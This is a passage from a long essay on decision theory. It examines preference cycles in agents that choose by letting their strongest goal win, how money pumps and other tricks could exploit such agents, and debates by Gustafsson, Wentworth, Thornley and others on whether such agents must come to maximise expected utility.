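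| Option | Values | Largest loss without *c* | Largest loss with *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 5, 2 | 1 | 4 |
| *b* | 3, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| *c* | 0, 6 | – | 5 |

Without *c*, the agent chooses *a*. Making *c* available raises the highest possible value for goal 2 from 3 to 6. Choosing *a* would now mean a much larger loss on goal 2, so the agent chooses *b*. Under the adding rule, the agent chooses *a* with or without *c*.

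Decision theorists call this rule minimax regret, and usually apply it to possible states of the world instead of goals. *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (Halpern and Leung, 2016) defines the regret in a state as the best result on the menu for that state minus the result the agent gets. The agent takes the option with the smallest worst-case regret. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) notes that this rule is well known to depend on the menu. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) gives the example of a player who finds three of her four actions equally good. When one of these three becomes unavailable, she no longer finds the other two equally good, so no single ranking of the actions can describe her choices.

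*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) proves that any option that is best in at least one state can become the minimax-regret choice if the right alternative is added. The same is true of any option that scores highest for at least one goal. Suppose the animal uses the minimax-regret rule, and a fourth place is worth 10 to its food goal and −10 to the other two. Food would lose 8 at A, 10 at B and 9 at C, which is more than any other goal would lose at those places. Water and safety would each lose 12 at the fourth place, so the animal goes to A. If the fourth place is instead worth 10 to water and −10 to the others, the animal goes to B, and if it is worth 10 to safety and −10 to the others, the animal goes to C.

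Losing an option can also make an agent abandon a plan. Suppose the agent sets out for *b* while *c* is available, and *c* then disappears. If the agent recalculates each goal's loss from the remaining options, it turns back for *a*. Halpern and Leung consider agents that keep lost opportunities in the comparison. Such an agent would still measure goal 2's loss against 6 and carry on to *b*. They prove that such an agent never reverses its plans if it learns nothing new along the way. If it does learn something, keeping lost opportunities in the comparison is still necessary to prevent reversals, but not always enough. Many decision theorists would object that an agent has no reason to care about options it can no longer take.

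### Loops that come from changing needs

An animal's preferences can be consistent even if it eats, drinks and then eats again, seeming to switch its preference between food and water each time. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* (Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik, 2004) gives the example of a diner who prefers lamb to ice cream before dinner, ice cream to coffee straight after it, and coffee to lamb a few minutes later. These choices form a loop only because the diner's state changes between them.

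A single utility function can produce such loops if it covers bodily states as well as outcomes. The penalty used earlier for two needs, the sum of the squared deficits, is an example. Suppose hunger is 10, thirst is 9.5, and each bite or drink lowers its deficit by 1. Eating would reduce the penalty by 10² − 9² = 19 and drinking would reduce it by 9.5² − 8.5² = 18, so the animal eats. Another bite would then reduce the penalty by only 17, compared with 18 for a drink, so the animal drinks. Another drink would then reduce it by only 16, compared with 17 for a bite, so the animal eats again.

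*Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* presents a theory in which an outcome is rewarding if it helps restore the body's internal balance. The formula in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* implies that the same food can be rewarding to a deprived animal and punishing to one that has already reached its target level.

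To find a real inconsistency, an observer has to offer the choices while the animal is in the same state. Schuck-Paim and colleagues tested how state affects starlings' choices between a larger meal after a longer wait and a smaller meal sooner. Each bird's training also included one of two inferior options, and its choice between the two meals seemed to depend on which one. Other researchers had interpreted this kind of effect as irrational. But one of the inferior options provided more food over time, so it left the birds less hungry. When the researchers gave extra food to equalise the birds' intake, they found no difference. In a separate test without any inferior option, changing the birds' intake was enough to change their choices. Each group had only six birds, and the effect in the group without extra food narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

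A forum post about animal research, *The non-Independence of superficially-Irrelevant Alternatives*, points out that the presence or absence of an option may also give an animal information that justifies changing its preference between two others. For instance, a patch of unripe berries might be a sign that better patches nearby will soon ripen. Neither explanation applies to the cycle among A, B and C, because the goals' values stay the same throughout and the set of places on offer gives no information about them.

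### Regret and small differences

The three-place cycle has a counterpart in regret theory, an account of human choice that the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden developed in the 1980s. In this theory, a person choosing between two bets compares their outcomes in every possible state of the world and gives disproportionate weight to large regrets.

Suppose the three goals in the table are instead three equally likely states, and the values are what bets A, B and C pay in each. Every bet gives an equal chance of 0, 1 or 2, so an expected-utility maximiser has no preference among them. Someone who especially dislikes large regrets prefers A to B, because choosing B could mean getting 2 less than A would have paid, while choosing A could mean getting at most 1 less than B would have paid. For the same reason, this person prefers B to C and C to A. Regret theory adds up the regrets across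 states, so it is closer to squaring the gaps than to counting only the largest.

In *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory*, Loomes and Sugden acknowledge that these cycles raise the question of how people choose among more than two options. They generalise the theory so that a person with cyclic preferences doesn't keep switching forever or trade away everything.

Cycles can also arise from ignoring small differences, as in Tversky's experiments. In one of his examples, an employer hires the more intelligent of two applicants, but if their IQ scores differ by only a few points, the employer treats them as equally intelligent and hires the more experienced one. Suppose the employer ignores differences of up to 3 points, and three applicants have scores of 120, 123 and 126 and six, four and two years of experience, respectively. The employer prefers the first to the second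 and the second to the third because of experience, but prefers the third to the first because of intelligence.

This cycle involves only two concerns, but it doesn't contradict the two-goal proof. The proof assumes that both goals report their gaps in full, whereas here one concern has no influence until its gap exceeds a threshold. An animal with two goals could cycle in the same way if small differences in danger had no effect on its choices and larger ones always outweighed food.

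To test whether people choose this way, Tversky used five gambles, ranging from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. Each 25-cent drop in payoff came with a slightly better chance of winning. He showed the chances as sectors of a disc, which made small differences in probability hard to judge. He first tested 18 Harvard students and selected the eight whose choices suggested a cycle. Over five weekly sessions, these students chose between each pair of gambles 20 times.

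Six of the eight students made intransitive choices, five of them to a statistically significant degree. One student chose the higher payoff in 75% to 85% of choices between neighbouring gambles, but chose the $5.00 gamble over the $4.00 one only 15% of the time. In a second experiment, 15 students selected from a group of 36 chose between college applicants, and about 31% of the sets of three applicants produced a cycle, compared with about 20% predicted by the best-fitting transitive model. None of these students had noticed the inconsistency. One thought he must have made a mistake, but when he heard the rule explained, he called it "a reasonable way to make choices".

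Tversky selected students who seemed likely to cycle and designed the options to produce cycles, so the experiments don't show how common cycles are. *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences* (2020) reports that early replications of the gambling experiment supported Tversky but later work cast doubt on the evidence. *Transitivity of preferences* (2011) re-examined his data and more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and argues that there is no unambiguous evidence of intransitive preferences.

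Tversky doubted that such choices are necessarily irrational. Comparing options one dimension at a time is often easier than working out an overall value for each, and may give nearly the same answers. This shortcut relies on nobody having designed the options to exploit it, as Tversky did in his experiments. A similar defence could apply to a winner-take-all agent if totals were difficult to calculate. But if its goals have already reported their values for every option, adding them up takes little extra work.

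### The strongest complaint

Moral philosophers have debated a version of the gap rule with people in place of goals. Thomas Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if it violates any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Under the Complaint Model, which is one interpretation of his view, a person can reject an arrangement if her complaint against it is larger than anyone else's complaint against any alternative. Her complaint is larger the more she would lose and the worse off she would be.

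In *Should Losses Count?*, Voorhoeve makes the model precise by converting each person's well-being into its moral value, for instance by taking the square root, so that a gain counts for more when a person has little. A complaint is a loss of moral value. Suppose a council can either improve a park for Bob or remove a wall that blocks Ann's view of the sea. Improving the park would leave Ann's well-being at 49 and Bob's at 52, while removing the wall would leave Ann's at 79 and Bob's at 48. Ann's complaint against the park is √79 − √49 = 1.9 and Bob's complaint against removing the wall is √52 − √48 = 0.3, so the council removes the wall.

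The model is meant to avoid adding up benefits across people. By the two-goal proof, however, it always gives the same answer as adding up moral values when only two people are involved. With three people it can differ, and Bertil Tungodden objected that it can then produce cycles. Voorhoeve's example has three arrangements, here labelled P, Q and R, with these moral values:

| Person | P | Q | R |
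|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 8 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Bob | 4 | 6.5 | 7 |
| Charlize | 4 | 5 | 7 |

Q beats P because Bob would lose 2.5 under P, while Ann would lose only 2 under Q. R beats Q because Charlize would lose 2 under Q, while Ann would lose only 1.5 under R. But P beats R because Ann would lose 3.5 under R, while Bob and Charlize would each lose 3 under P. R has the highest total, 18.5, and P the lowest, 16.

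Voorhoeve replies that these choices aren't intransitive. If losses matter morally, choosing P when the alternative is Q differs from choosing P when the alternative is R, because people lose different amounts. The three comparisons then involve six different options, so no option appears in more than one comparison.

This resembles the point that lamb before dinner is a different option from lamb after dinner. But a hungry diner can choose between any two of the dishes, whereas nobody can face a choice between "P when the alternative is Q" and "R when the alternative is Q". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that redescribing options to rescue a theory may give the agent preferences about impossible options, and that it may make the conditions on preferences trivial, because a new description could excuse almost any choice.

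The reply is also more convincing for people than for goals. Ann may have a moral claim to a benefit she could have had, so her loss may matter in itself. A food goal covers only the amount of food, and place A has the same amount whether the alternative is B or C.

Voorhoeve rejects the Complaint Model for a reason that doesn't depend on cycles. On his imaginary island, 900 patients live a day's drive apart along a one-way coastal road, and each gets steadily worse until treatment arrives. If the driver takes a road called Alpha, treatment reaches patient 1 on day 1, patient 2 on day 2 and so on, up to patient 900 on day 900. If the driver takes another road, Omega, treatment reaches patient 900 on day 2, patient 1 on day 3 and so on, up to patient 899 on day 901. Patient 900 would wait 898 days longer under Alpha, while each of the others would wait only two days longer under Omega. The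 strongest complaint therefore favours Omega, even though 899 patients get treatment later and the total waiting time rises by 900 days.

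## Whether the agent can be exploited

### Three trades and a loss

An agent that chooses by comparing how much each of its goals would lose can prefer place A to B, B to C and C to A. Someone who controls access to the three places can then exploit it by offering a series of swaps that leads back to where it started. Suppose the agent is an animal, and each swap involves something, perhaps a tiring walk, that lowers the value to every goal by 0.1. The animal starts with an afternoon at A, worth 2 to its food goal, 1 to its water goal and 0 to its safety goal.

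| Swap | Winning goal | What it gains | What each other goal loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A for C | Safety | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| C for B | Water | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| B for A | Food | 1.9 | 1.1 |

After three swaps the animal has A again but scores 0.3 lower on every goal. Earlier payments don't affect the next contest, so the trader can start another round.

At a price of *p* per swap, the winning goal gains 2 − *p* and each of the others loses 1 + *p*. The animal stops trading when the price reaches 0.5, because the gain and each loss are then both 1.5. At a price of 0.49, a full round of three swaps leaves each goal 1.47 worse off.

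The trader can charge more if the price falls on one goal alone. If that goal is food, the animal accepts any price below 1. If it is a fourth goal, which depends on stored energy but not on the place, the animal accepts any price below 2. The fourth goal's loss has no effect until it exceeds the winning goal's gain.

An agent using the adding rule refuses the first swap, since the total would fall from 3 to 2.7. An agent with level reports also refuses it, because A scores 2 and C scores 1.9 after the price. An agent with loss reports and only two goals has no cycle that can be exploited.

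Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, retells the first published example of a money pump, from 1955. A candidate for a professorship favours prestige when salaries are close and money when they are far apart, so the candidate's preferences among three contracts form a cycle. The dean charges $20 for each change of contract, and after three changes the candidate has the original offer and $60 less.

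### Four premises

A loss of this kind shows a fault in the agent's preferences only if four premises hold:

- the agent accepts any trade it prefers;
- its preferences stay the same throughout;
- somebody can make the offers;
- paying for something one could have kept for free is a sign of a fault.

A winner-take-all agent accepts every trade it prefers if its selector only compares the offer with what the agent has. A bonus for the current activity, like the one that reduces dithering, can make it refuse some or all of these trades. With a bonus of 0.8 for staying put, the animal trades only at prices below 0.1, and with a bonus of 1 it doesn't trade at all. But the designer has to match the bonus to the gaps in value. If all the goals' values doubled, an animal with a bonus of 1 would again pay up to 0.5 a swap.

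An animal's preferences may not last long. If it ate at A and drank at B between swaps, its needs would change, and it would have gained a meal and a drink from the swaps. To exploit the animal, the trader has to finish the round of swaps before that happens.

Few animals will ever meet a trader who can offer all three places in the right order. Gustafsson considers this irrelevant because he holds that rational preferences must not lead to a violation of rationality in any possible situation, however unlikely. That may be the right standard for a theory of rationality, but an engineer would also want to know how much the agent is likely to lose.

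Economists measure exploitability with the money pump index, which *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (2026) illustrates with a shopper. At one set of prices, the shopper pays 11 for a first bundle of goods when a second would cost 8. At another, the shopper pays 9 for the second bundle when the first would cost 7. The first purchase suggests that the shopper prefers the first bundle, and the second purchase suggests the reverse, so the two choices form a cycle. A trader who bought the cheaper bundle each time and sold the shopper the more expensive one would make 3 + 2 = 5 on sales of 20. The index averages such losses over all the cycles in a person's choices, so it measures how costly the cycles are but not how often they occur.

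The last premise also needs a qualification, because a trader who knows more than the agent can profit even when the agent's preferences are sensible. Gustafsson therefore requires that the agent know the whole series of offers in advance, but an agent who knows the series may not accept every offer.

### Goals that look ahead

If the animal were certain to make all three swaps, accepting the first would leave every goal 0.3 worse off, so no goal would give the animal a reason to accept it. But an animal that knows the series of offers can also work out what it would do at each later one, starting with the last choice and working back to the first. This is called *backward induction*.

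Suppose a refusal ends the offers. The animal would accept the last one, swapping B for A. Accepting the second offer therefore leads to A with 0.3 deducted, while refusing it leaves C with 0.1 deducted. Safety would lose 2.2 by accepting and the other goals would each lose 0.8 by refusing, so the animal would refuse. The first offer is then a choice between keeping A and taking C with 0.1 deducted. Safety wins by 1.9 to 1.1, and the animal makes one swap and stops. Its safety goal is better off than it was at A, so the animal has not lost the 0.1 for nothing.

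Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money pump with foresight*, found a money pump that backward induction doesn't stop. In it, a persistent trader repeats an offer after the agent refuses. But backward induction then requires the agent to trust that it will choose rationally in future, even after it has chosen irrationally. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (2020) avoids this assumption by using decision trees in which every choice that backward induction recommends leaves no further choices to make.

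*Money-Pump Arguments* includes a tree of this kind, the Upfront Money Pump. The agent starts with A, and the trader makes up to three offers. Accepting any of them ends the series:

1. Pay a small price and keep A.
2. Swap A for B at no charge.
3. Swap A for C at no charge.

For the animal with three goals, the price is again 0.1 to each goal. At the third offer, safety would win by 2 to 1 and the animal would take C. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, where water would win by 2 to 1 and the animal would take B. So the first offer is a choice between B and paying for A. Food would gain 1.9 from paying and the other two goals would each lose 1.1, so the animal pays. It could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers. As before, it will pay any price below 0.5.

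### Does the answer work on a contest?

Gustafsson's tree works on a contest between goals if each goal's values correctly predict which goals will win later. The animal doesn't need to trust its future rationality, because its selector's rule determines what it will do at each point. Goals that look ahead in other ways escape this pump but not the first one:

| What the goals expect | Three swaps at 0.1 each | Upfront Money Pump |
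|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the present offer | Ends with A, every goal down 0.3 | Ends with C, pays nothing |
| To control every later choice themselves | Ends with A, every goal down 0.3 | Ends with C, pays nothing |
| The goals that will really win | Ends with C, every goal pays 0.1 | Ends with A, every goal pays 0.1 |

The middle row applies to goals that learned their values by separate Q-learning. In the Upfront Money Pump, each of these goals assigns a lower value to paying at the first offer than to refusing, because its values are calculated as if the animal will later get the place that goal ranks highest. This assumption is wrong, but it happens to protect the animal from exploitation.

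Foresight therefore changes which money pump works on the agent, but the agent can still be exploited. The trader has to know how the agent's goals account for future choices, and can find out by trying one pump and then the other.

An animal that could stick to a plan of refusing every offer would keep A without paying anything. Gustafsson considers several versions of this defence and rejects them all. If the animal keeps its preferences, following the plan means choosing against them at the last offer. If it changes its preferences to suit the plan, that suggests there was something wrong with the original ones. If it makes itself unable to deviate, it has used an option that wasn't in the decision tree, and that option could require it to give something up.

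The last of these objections is weaker against a machine, because a designer can build in a lock that makes the agent keep what it has. At the first offer, a free lock on A is better for every goal than paying the trader, and food's stake of 2 is large enough that the animal chooses the lock over B. But if the lock costs more than the trader charges, the animal pays the trader. Rabinowicz accepts that nobody can exploit an agent that sticks to its plans, but argues that rationality doesn't require an agent to do so. A designer may care more about the protection than about whether rationality requires sticking to plans.

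Research on legislatures also suggests that foresight in the members doesn't necessarily protect the group. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) recounts Richard McKelvey's 1976 result that whoever sets the agenda can use majority cycles to reach any outcome, if the range of policies is rich enough and the voters are myopic. The paper's own model gives the voters foresight and prevents the agenda setter from committing to future proposals. In this model, the agenda setter still gets her favourite outcome in every equilibrium, whatever the initial policy, provided that preferences meet a condition the paper calls manipulability.

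An agenda setter's power also depends on the procedure. According to *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*, earlier work found that strategic voting greatly reduces this power, but that work considered only one type of agenda. The setter regains some power when all the types commonly used in parliaments are allowed. These models use majority votes, so they don't directly apply to a contest decided by the largest gap.

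### Pumps without a cycle

Level reports don't produce cycles when outcomes are certain, but they violate the independence axiom. A trader who uses coin flips can exploit this violation if the agent looks ahead.

As in the earlier example, option *a* is worth 1 to goal 1 only, and option *b* is worth 1 to goal 2 only. The agent has *a*. The trader will toss a coin and, if it lands tails, offer to swap *a* for *b* with a bonus of 0.02 for goal 2. The agent would accept, because the swap is worth 1.02 to goal 2, while keeping *a* is worth only 1 to goal 1. Before the toss, the expected value is therefore 0.5 for goal 1 and 0.51 for goal 2.

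The trader now offers to leave in return for a payment that takes 0.4 from each goal. Paying would leave goal 1 with 0.6, which is higher than goal 2's report of 0.51, so the agent pays. Its goals end up with 0.6 and −0.4, but refusing both the payment and the swap would have left them with 1 and 0. A myopic agent with level reports would refuse to pay, because it would compare *a* with the payment to *a* without it.

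Gustafsson also defends independence with money pumps, but for continuity he finds only something close to a money pump. An animal that ranks safety above any amount of food would give up the same small meal to remove a chance of attack, whether that chance was one in ten or one in a billion. A trader could therefore take a meal in exchange for protection that the animal would almost never need. This falls short of a money pump because the animal might need the protection, so it doesn't give up the meal for nothing.

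### Giving every goal a veto

John Wentworth's forum post *Why Subagents?* describes a way of combining goals that resists all these pumps. Under the *unanimity rule*, the agent makes a change only if the result is no worse for any of its goals. In his example, one goal is to have pepperoni on a pizza and the other is to have mushrooms. The agent will swap a plain pizza for one with either topping, and swap that for one with both. It won't swap pepperoni for mushrooms or the reverse.

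Each trade that this agent accepts leaves every goal at least as well satisfied as before, so no series of such trades can return it to its starting point with a loss. This holds even if the agent has no foresight and the trader knows everything about it. In the example with three places, every swap would leave two of the goals less well satisfied, so the animal stays where it started.

Wentworth shows that if there are finitely many options, a committee of this kind can represent any preferences that contain no cycles, although it may need many members. In a comment on *Why Subagents?*, a reader objected that the argument seemed to depend entirely on requiring unanimity, and Wentworth agreed that it mostly does. The winner-take-all agent also consists of several goals, each with consistent preferences, but it doesn't require them to agree, so its overall preferences can form cycles.

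The unanimity rule avoids cycles by leaving some pairs of options unranked. The agent keeps whichever it already has of pepperoni and mushrooms. It isn't indifferent between them, because an indifferent agent would swap if paid a penny, and this one refuses unless the swap satisfies both goals.

Such gaps can harm the agent. In Simpkins's rabbit example, on the wolf-avoiding goal, running left to safety scores 1.35 higher than running right, but on the food goal it scores 0.18 lower. If the rabbit is already running right, the food goal blocks the turn and the rabbit runs into the wolf. Nobody can exploit this rabbit with a money pump, but it would be better off under the winner-take-all rule, which makes it turn.

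The rule also lets whoever sets the starting point influence the outcome. If someone puts the animal at B, it stays at B. Another reader asked what the pizza agent would choose if it had neither topping, and Wentworth replied that its preferences don't determine the answer. The rule can also block two trades that together would benefit every goal. The later post *Why Not Subagents?* proposes agreements between the goals to solve this.

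### Gaps are different from cycles

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) argues that a large family of theorems connects consistent preferences with avoiding dominated strategies. In one example, Alice has 8 apples and an orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples and another for 3. She ends up with 5 apples and an orange, so she would have done better not to trade, however she values the two fruits.

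The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that no theorem shows that agents who don't maximise expected utility must pursue dominated strategies. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, for instance, derives a utility function from four conditions on preferences, without reference to trades or losses. Money-pump arguments connect violations of those conditions to losses, but they depend on further assumptions about how an agent chooses.

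Thornley's main objection concerns completeness. Suppose an agent has no preference between A and B, even when one of them comes at a small price. It might swap A for B and then pay to swap back. As *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains, Thornley's solution is for the agent never to accept anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. The agent can then swap A for B, but it won't pay to get A back. Sami Petersen has since formalised this rule and shown that it protects agents with incomplete preferences from money pumps.

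In Gustafsson's money pump for such agents, a cautious agent pays a little at the start to avoid a series of trades that might end with it paying more. The argument assumes that a choice should depend only on the options still available, not on those the agent has turned down. Thornley's rule conflicts with that assumption. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* agrees with Thornley and Petersen, and concludes that rational agents need not maximise expected utility.

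This does little to defend winner-take-all choice. Between any two options, either one goal has the largest gap or there is a tie that the smallest price would break, so the agent's preferences have no incompleteness that could protect it. Its problem is that its preferences form a cycle, and Gustafsson's argument against cycles doesn't assume completeness.

A designer could add Thornley's rule to the animal with three goals. In the Upfront Money Pump, the animal would refuse to pay for A. It would then have to refuse B, because it likes B less than the paid-for A it turned down, and C, because it likes C less than B. It would keep A for free. But at the last offer, the rule would override the safety goal, even though that goal has the strongest report. An agent with gaps but no cycles never has to override a preference in this way if it knows the offers in advance. The repaired animal also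 has to remember what it has turned down, so the strongest current report no longer determines its action.

Thornley's point that no theorem covers agents in general is also compatible with a theorem about agents made of numerical goals, such as Critch's result on weighted sums. Critch's result assumes that each goal already has a utility function. The winner-take-all agent's goals do, so incompleteness doesn't exempt the agent from the result.

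An agent that maximises expected utility can also make a dominated choice. *Savage Without Monotonicity* describes cases with infinitely many possible states, where one act does better than another throughout an event with positive probability, yet both have the same expected utility. The event divides into infinitely many parts, each with zero probability, and the improvements shrink towards zero across them. This doesn't arise in a choice among three places with known values.

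### Any behaviour maximises something

Rohin Shah's post *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* raises the more basic problem that any fixed way of behaving maximises some utility function. One such function assigns 1 to whatever the agent would do after a given history and 0 to anything else. A robot that only twitches maximises a function like this, and so does the animal that gives up 0.3 to return to where it began.

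Calling an agent incoherent therefore means nothing unless we limit what its utility function can depend on. If the function can depend only on where the animal ends up and what it has given up, no function fits the round trip. Shah points out that a utility function that depends only on the state of the world at one moment rules out more behaviour than one that depends on whole histories, but can't capture everything people care about.

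To limit which outcomes count as different, Gustafsson proposes treating two outcomes as the same if rationality requires indifference between them. In his example, somebody prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and Rome to mountaineering, but prefers mountaineering to staying at home when those are the only options, because staying at home would then make them a coward. The person may reasonably care about cowardice, so staying at home instead of mountaineering can count as a different outcome from staying at home instead of visiting Rome. A difference only in which other options were available wouldn't be enough.

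A winner-take-all agent's goals can limit how far it can be exploited. Under the animal's food goal, A has a value of 2 whether the animal has been there all day or has just come from B, and the same is true of its other goals. The round trip is therefore a loss by those values, even though it would be a success under some other function. If one of the goals gave value to movement for its own sake, as in one of moridinamael's simulations, the round trip would have some value under that goal, and the animal might have good reason to give something up for it.

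### What an exploiter needs

Cycles are only one of the weaknesses that an outsider could use. The others require less knowledge or less control over the agent's surroundings:

| Method | What the exploiter must know | What the exploiter must control | Does it work on the adding rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money pump | Which goal wins each contest, and how the goals look ahead | All the options and the order of the offers | No |
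| Extra option on the menu | Which goal values the desired outcome most | One more option, which the agent won't take | No |
| Lure | How strongly one goal responds to something nearby | One object close to the agent | Sometimes, but other goals can outweigh it |
| Exaggerated report | Roughly how high the other reports can go | One goal's report, or the signals that affect it | Yes |

A money pump is the most demanding way to exploit the agent, because the exploiter must control every option and the order of the offers. Someone with that much control could often gain more by withholding what the agent needs. The pump clearly demonstrates what is wrong with the agent's preferences, but it is probably not the most likely way for the agent to lose.

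An exploiter can manipulate an agent whose rule measures losses against the best available option by changing which options are available. In the earlier example, adding the fourth place sends the animal to A. The exploiter needs a real place, or a convincing imitation, but never has to give it up. This doesn't take anything from the animal directly, so the exploiter benefits only if it has some reason to want the animal at A.

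A lure requires even less, because the exploiter needs to understand only one of the agent's goals and doesn't have to arrange a series of choices. However, the exploiter must keep the lure close to the agent.

An exploiter can raise a goal's report without access to the agent's internal workings. For example, a rival who wanted the animal's food could frighten the animal away by playing a recording of a rustle in the grass. The rival could repeat this whenever the animal returned, for as long as the animal mistook the sound for a predator.

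## Whether such an agent would come to maximise expected utility

A winner-take-all agent might not keep its rule for choosing if every one of its goals could do better under another rule. The change could come from bargaining among the goals, from evolution or from a designer. None of these is certain to produce an agent that maximises expected utility.

### Bargaining over a pizza

John Wentworth once argued that an agent whose goals can veto changes may lack a utility function without being worse off. In *Why Not Subagents?*, he and David Lorell argue that this was wrong, because the goals could all gain from a contract that gives the agent a utility function.

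In their example, David and John share a pizza. They get three random offers to swap it for another one, and either of them can veto a swap. These are their utilities:

| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can get stuck with mushroom when two swaps would have got them pepperoni. If refusing to swap two toppings in either direction means that they are equally good, no utility function fits these choices. Mushroom would have to be exactly as good as anchovy, and anchovy exactly as good as pepperoni, yet both John and David prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

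Under the contract, John and David each give up one of these vetoes. The pair then ranks all the toppings, in the order sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese. The adding rule with equal weights gives the same order, with totals of 8, 5, 4, 3 and 0.

Whether both gain depends on which offers are common. Suppose, with invented numbers, that on 20 evenings they have mushroom and can swap it for anchovy, and on 60 others they have anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. If both give up their vetoes, David gains 2 on each of the 20 evenings and loses 1 on each of the 60. He ends up 20 worse off, so he won't sign.

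Wentworth and Lorell's solution is to randomise. When the two sign, a random draw gives David a one in three chance of losing his veto. On average, they then replace anchovy with pepperoni on 20 evenings, as often as they replace mushroom with anchovy. They eat as much anchovy as before, but 20 more pepperoni pizzas and 20 fewer mushroom ones, which leaves each person 20 better off.

A contract like this is possible whenever the agent prefers one option to another and can't compare a third with either. If no such trio is left, the options fall into groups that the agent ranks from worst to best, with no preferences within a group. Numbering the groups in that order gives a utility function. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that only preferences that fit a utility function are stable, because any others still allow a contract worth signing.

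They also list weak points in the argument. David and John ignore the future when they trade but consider it when they sign the contract, which is odd unless a designer or evolution arranges the contract for them. The argument also assumes that both expect the same offers. If they disagree about how often each kind of offer will come, there may be no probabilities that both accept, although they might be able to bet on their disagreement. Bargaining can also break down. One reader pointed out that making contracts may take resources, and economists have proved that two parties who each hide what a deal is worth to them can't complete every worthwhile trade.

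### Thornley's reply

Elliott Thornley has proposed using incomplete preferences to build AI systems that don't resist being switched off, so a general pressure to complete such preferences would be a problem for his plan. He replied to Wentworth and Lorell that the vetoes cause the loss more than the gaps in the preferences do.

His alternative, the *Caprice rule*, lets an agent choose freely between options it can't compare, but doesn't let it choose a course of action it ranks below another available one. Suppose the agent has mushroom and knows it can swap the mushroom for anchovy and then the anchovy for pepperoni. Keeping the mushroom would be worse than making both swaps, so the agent makes at least the first. It ends with anchovy or pepperoni, and a contract couldn't improve on either outcome.

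The rule requires the agent to foresee the offers. But Thornley argues that an agent that doesn't foresee them has no reason to change. If it keeps its mushroom and never learns that pepperoni was on the way, it has made a mistake only in the sense that someone who didn't buy a winning lottery ticket has. A far-sighted designer might complete a short-sighted agent's preferences to avoid such losses, but could also leave them incomplete. Thornley takes arguments based on such losses to have been meant to support a different conclusion, that the agent would recognise its own losses and reform itself.

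Wentworth answered that an agent can be far-sighted and still not know which trades it will be offered. David and John may not know, when somebody offers them anchovy for their mushroom, whether a pepperoni offer will follow. Wentworth thinks small decision trees, which list every future offer, are a poor model of most situations.

Thornley extended the rule to cover this. If the agent thinks it has a 50% chance of being offered pepperoni, taking the anchovy is a gamble, which it can compare with keeping the mushroom. If it prefers the gamble, it takes the anchovy. If it has no preference, neither choice is a mistake by its own standards.

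Another reader objected that taking the anchovy, and then the pepperoni if offered, might bring something better than mushroom and could never bring anything the agent likes less. Shouldn't that settle it? Thornley replied that a principle strong enough to settle it would produce a preference cycle. Suppose the agent can't compare A with B, and slightly better or worse versions of each, marked + and −, don't change that. Under the principle:

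- B beats a coin toss between B− and A+, because it is better than B− and the agent can't compare it with A+.
- That toss beats A, because A+ is better than A and the agent can't compare B− with A.
- A beats a toss between A− and B+, for the same reason that B beat the first toss.
- The second toss beats B, because B+ is better than B.

So B beats B. An agent can reasonably reject a principle that leads there, even if it looks harmless in the pizza example.

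Thornley seems right that having gaps in its preferences doesn't by itself force an agent to fill them. But Wentworth noticed that in all of Thornley's counterexamples, the agent is indifferent to filling its gaps rather than opposed to it. If the agent acquires a preference for A over B, it will choose A, which its old preferences didn't rank below B, so they give it no reason to resist the change. Thornley accepts this as a serious limitation of his plan.

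### From vetoes to contests

A winner-take-all agent has few gaps to fill, but a contract between its goals can still improve the outcome for each of them. In the earlier example with states X and Y, each goal wins in one state, where it gets 1, and gets 0 in the other. The compromise action c would give both goals 0.8 in either state. If the states are equally common, each goal gets 0.5 on average under winner-take-all choice and would get 0.8 if the agent committed to taking c.

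Suppose the agent can make this commitment before it knows the state. If the goals' values correctly predict which goal will win later, committing has the higher value for both goals, and the agent commits under either type of report. Separate Q-learning instead calculates each goal's values as if that goal will control every later choice. Not committing then has a value of 0.95 for each goal, the average of the 1 and 0.9 it would get from its favourite actions. This is higher than the value of committing for both goals, so the agent does not commit and the waste continues.

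A contest also lacks the protection of a veto. Suppose state X comes up nine times in ten, so that without the commitment the expected value is 0.9 for goal 1 and 0.1 for goal 2, and suppose the commitment would give each of them 0.8. If goal 1 had a veto, it would block the commitment. In a contest with loss reports, goal 2 would lose 0.7 without the commitment and goal 1 would lose only 0.1 with it, so the agent commits and goal 1 is worse off. With level reports, goal 1 wins by 0.9 to 0.8 and the agent refuses, even though committing would raise the total from 1.0 to 1.6. Wentworth and Lorell's contracts always benefit everyone who signs, but a contest can accept contracts that don't.

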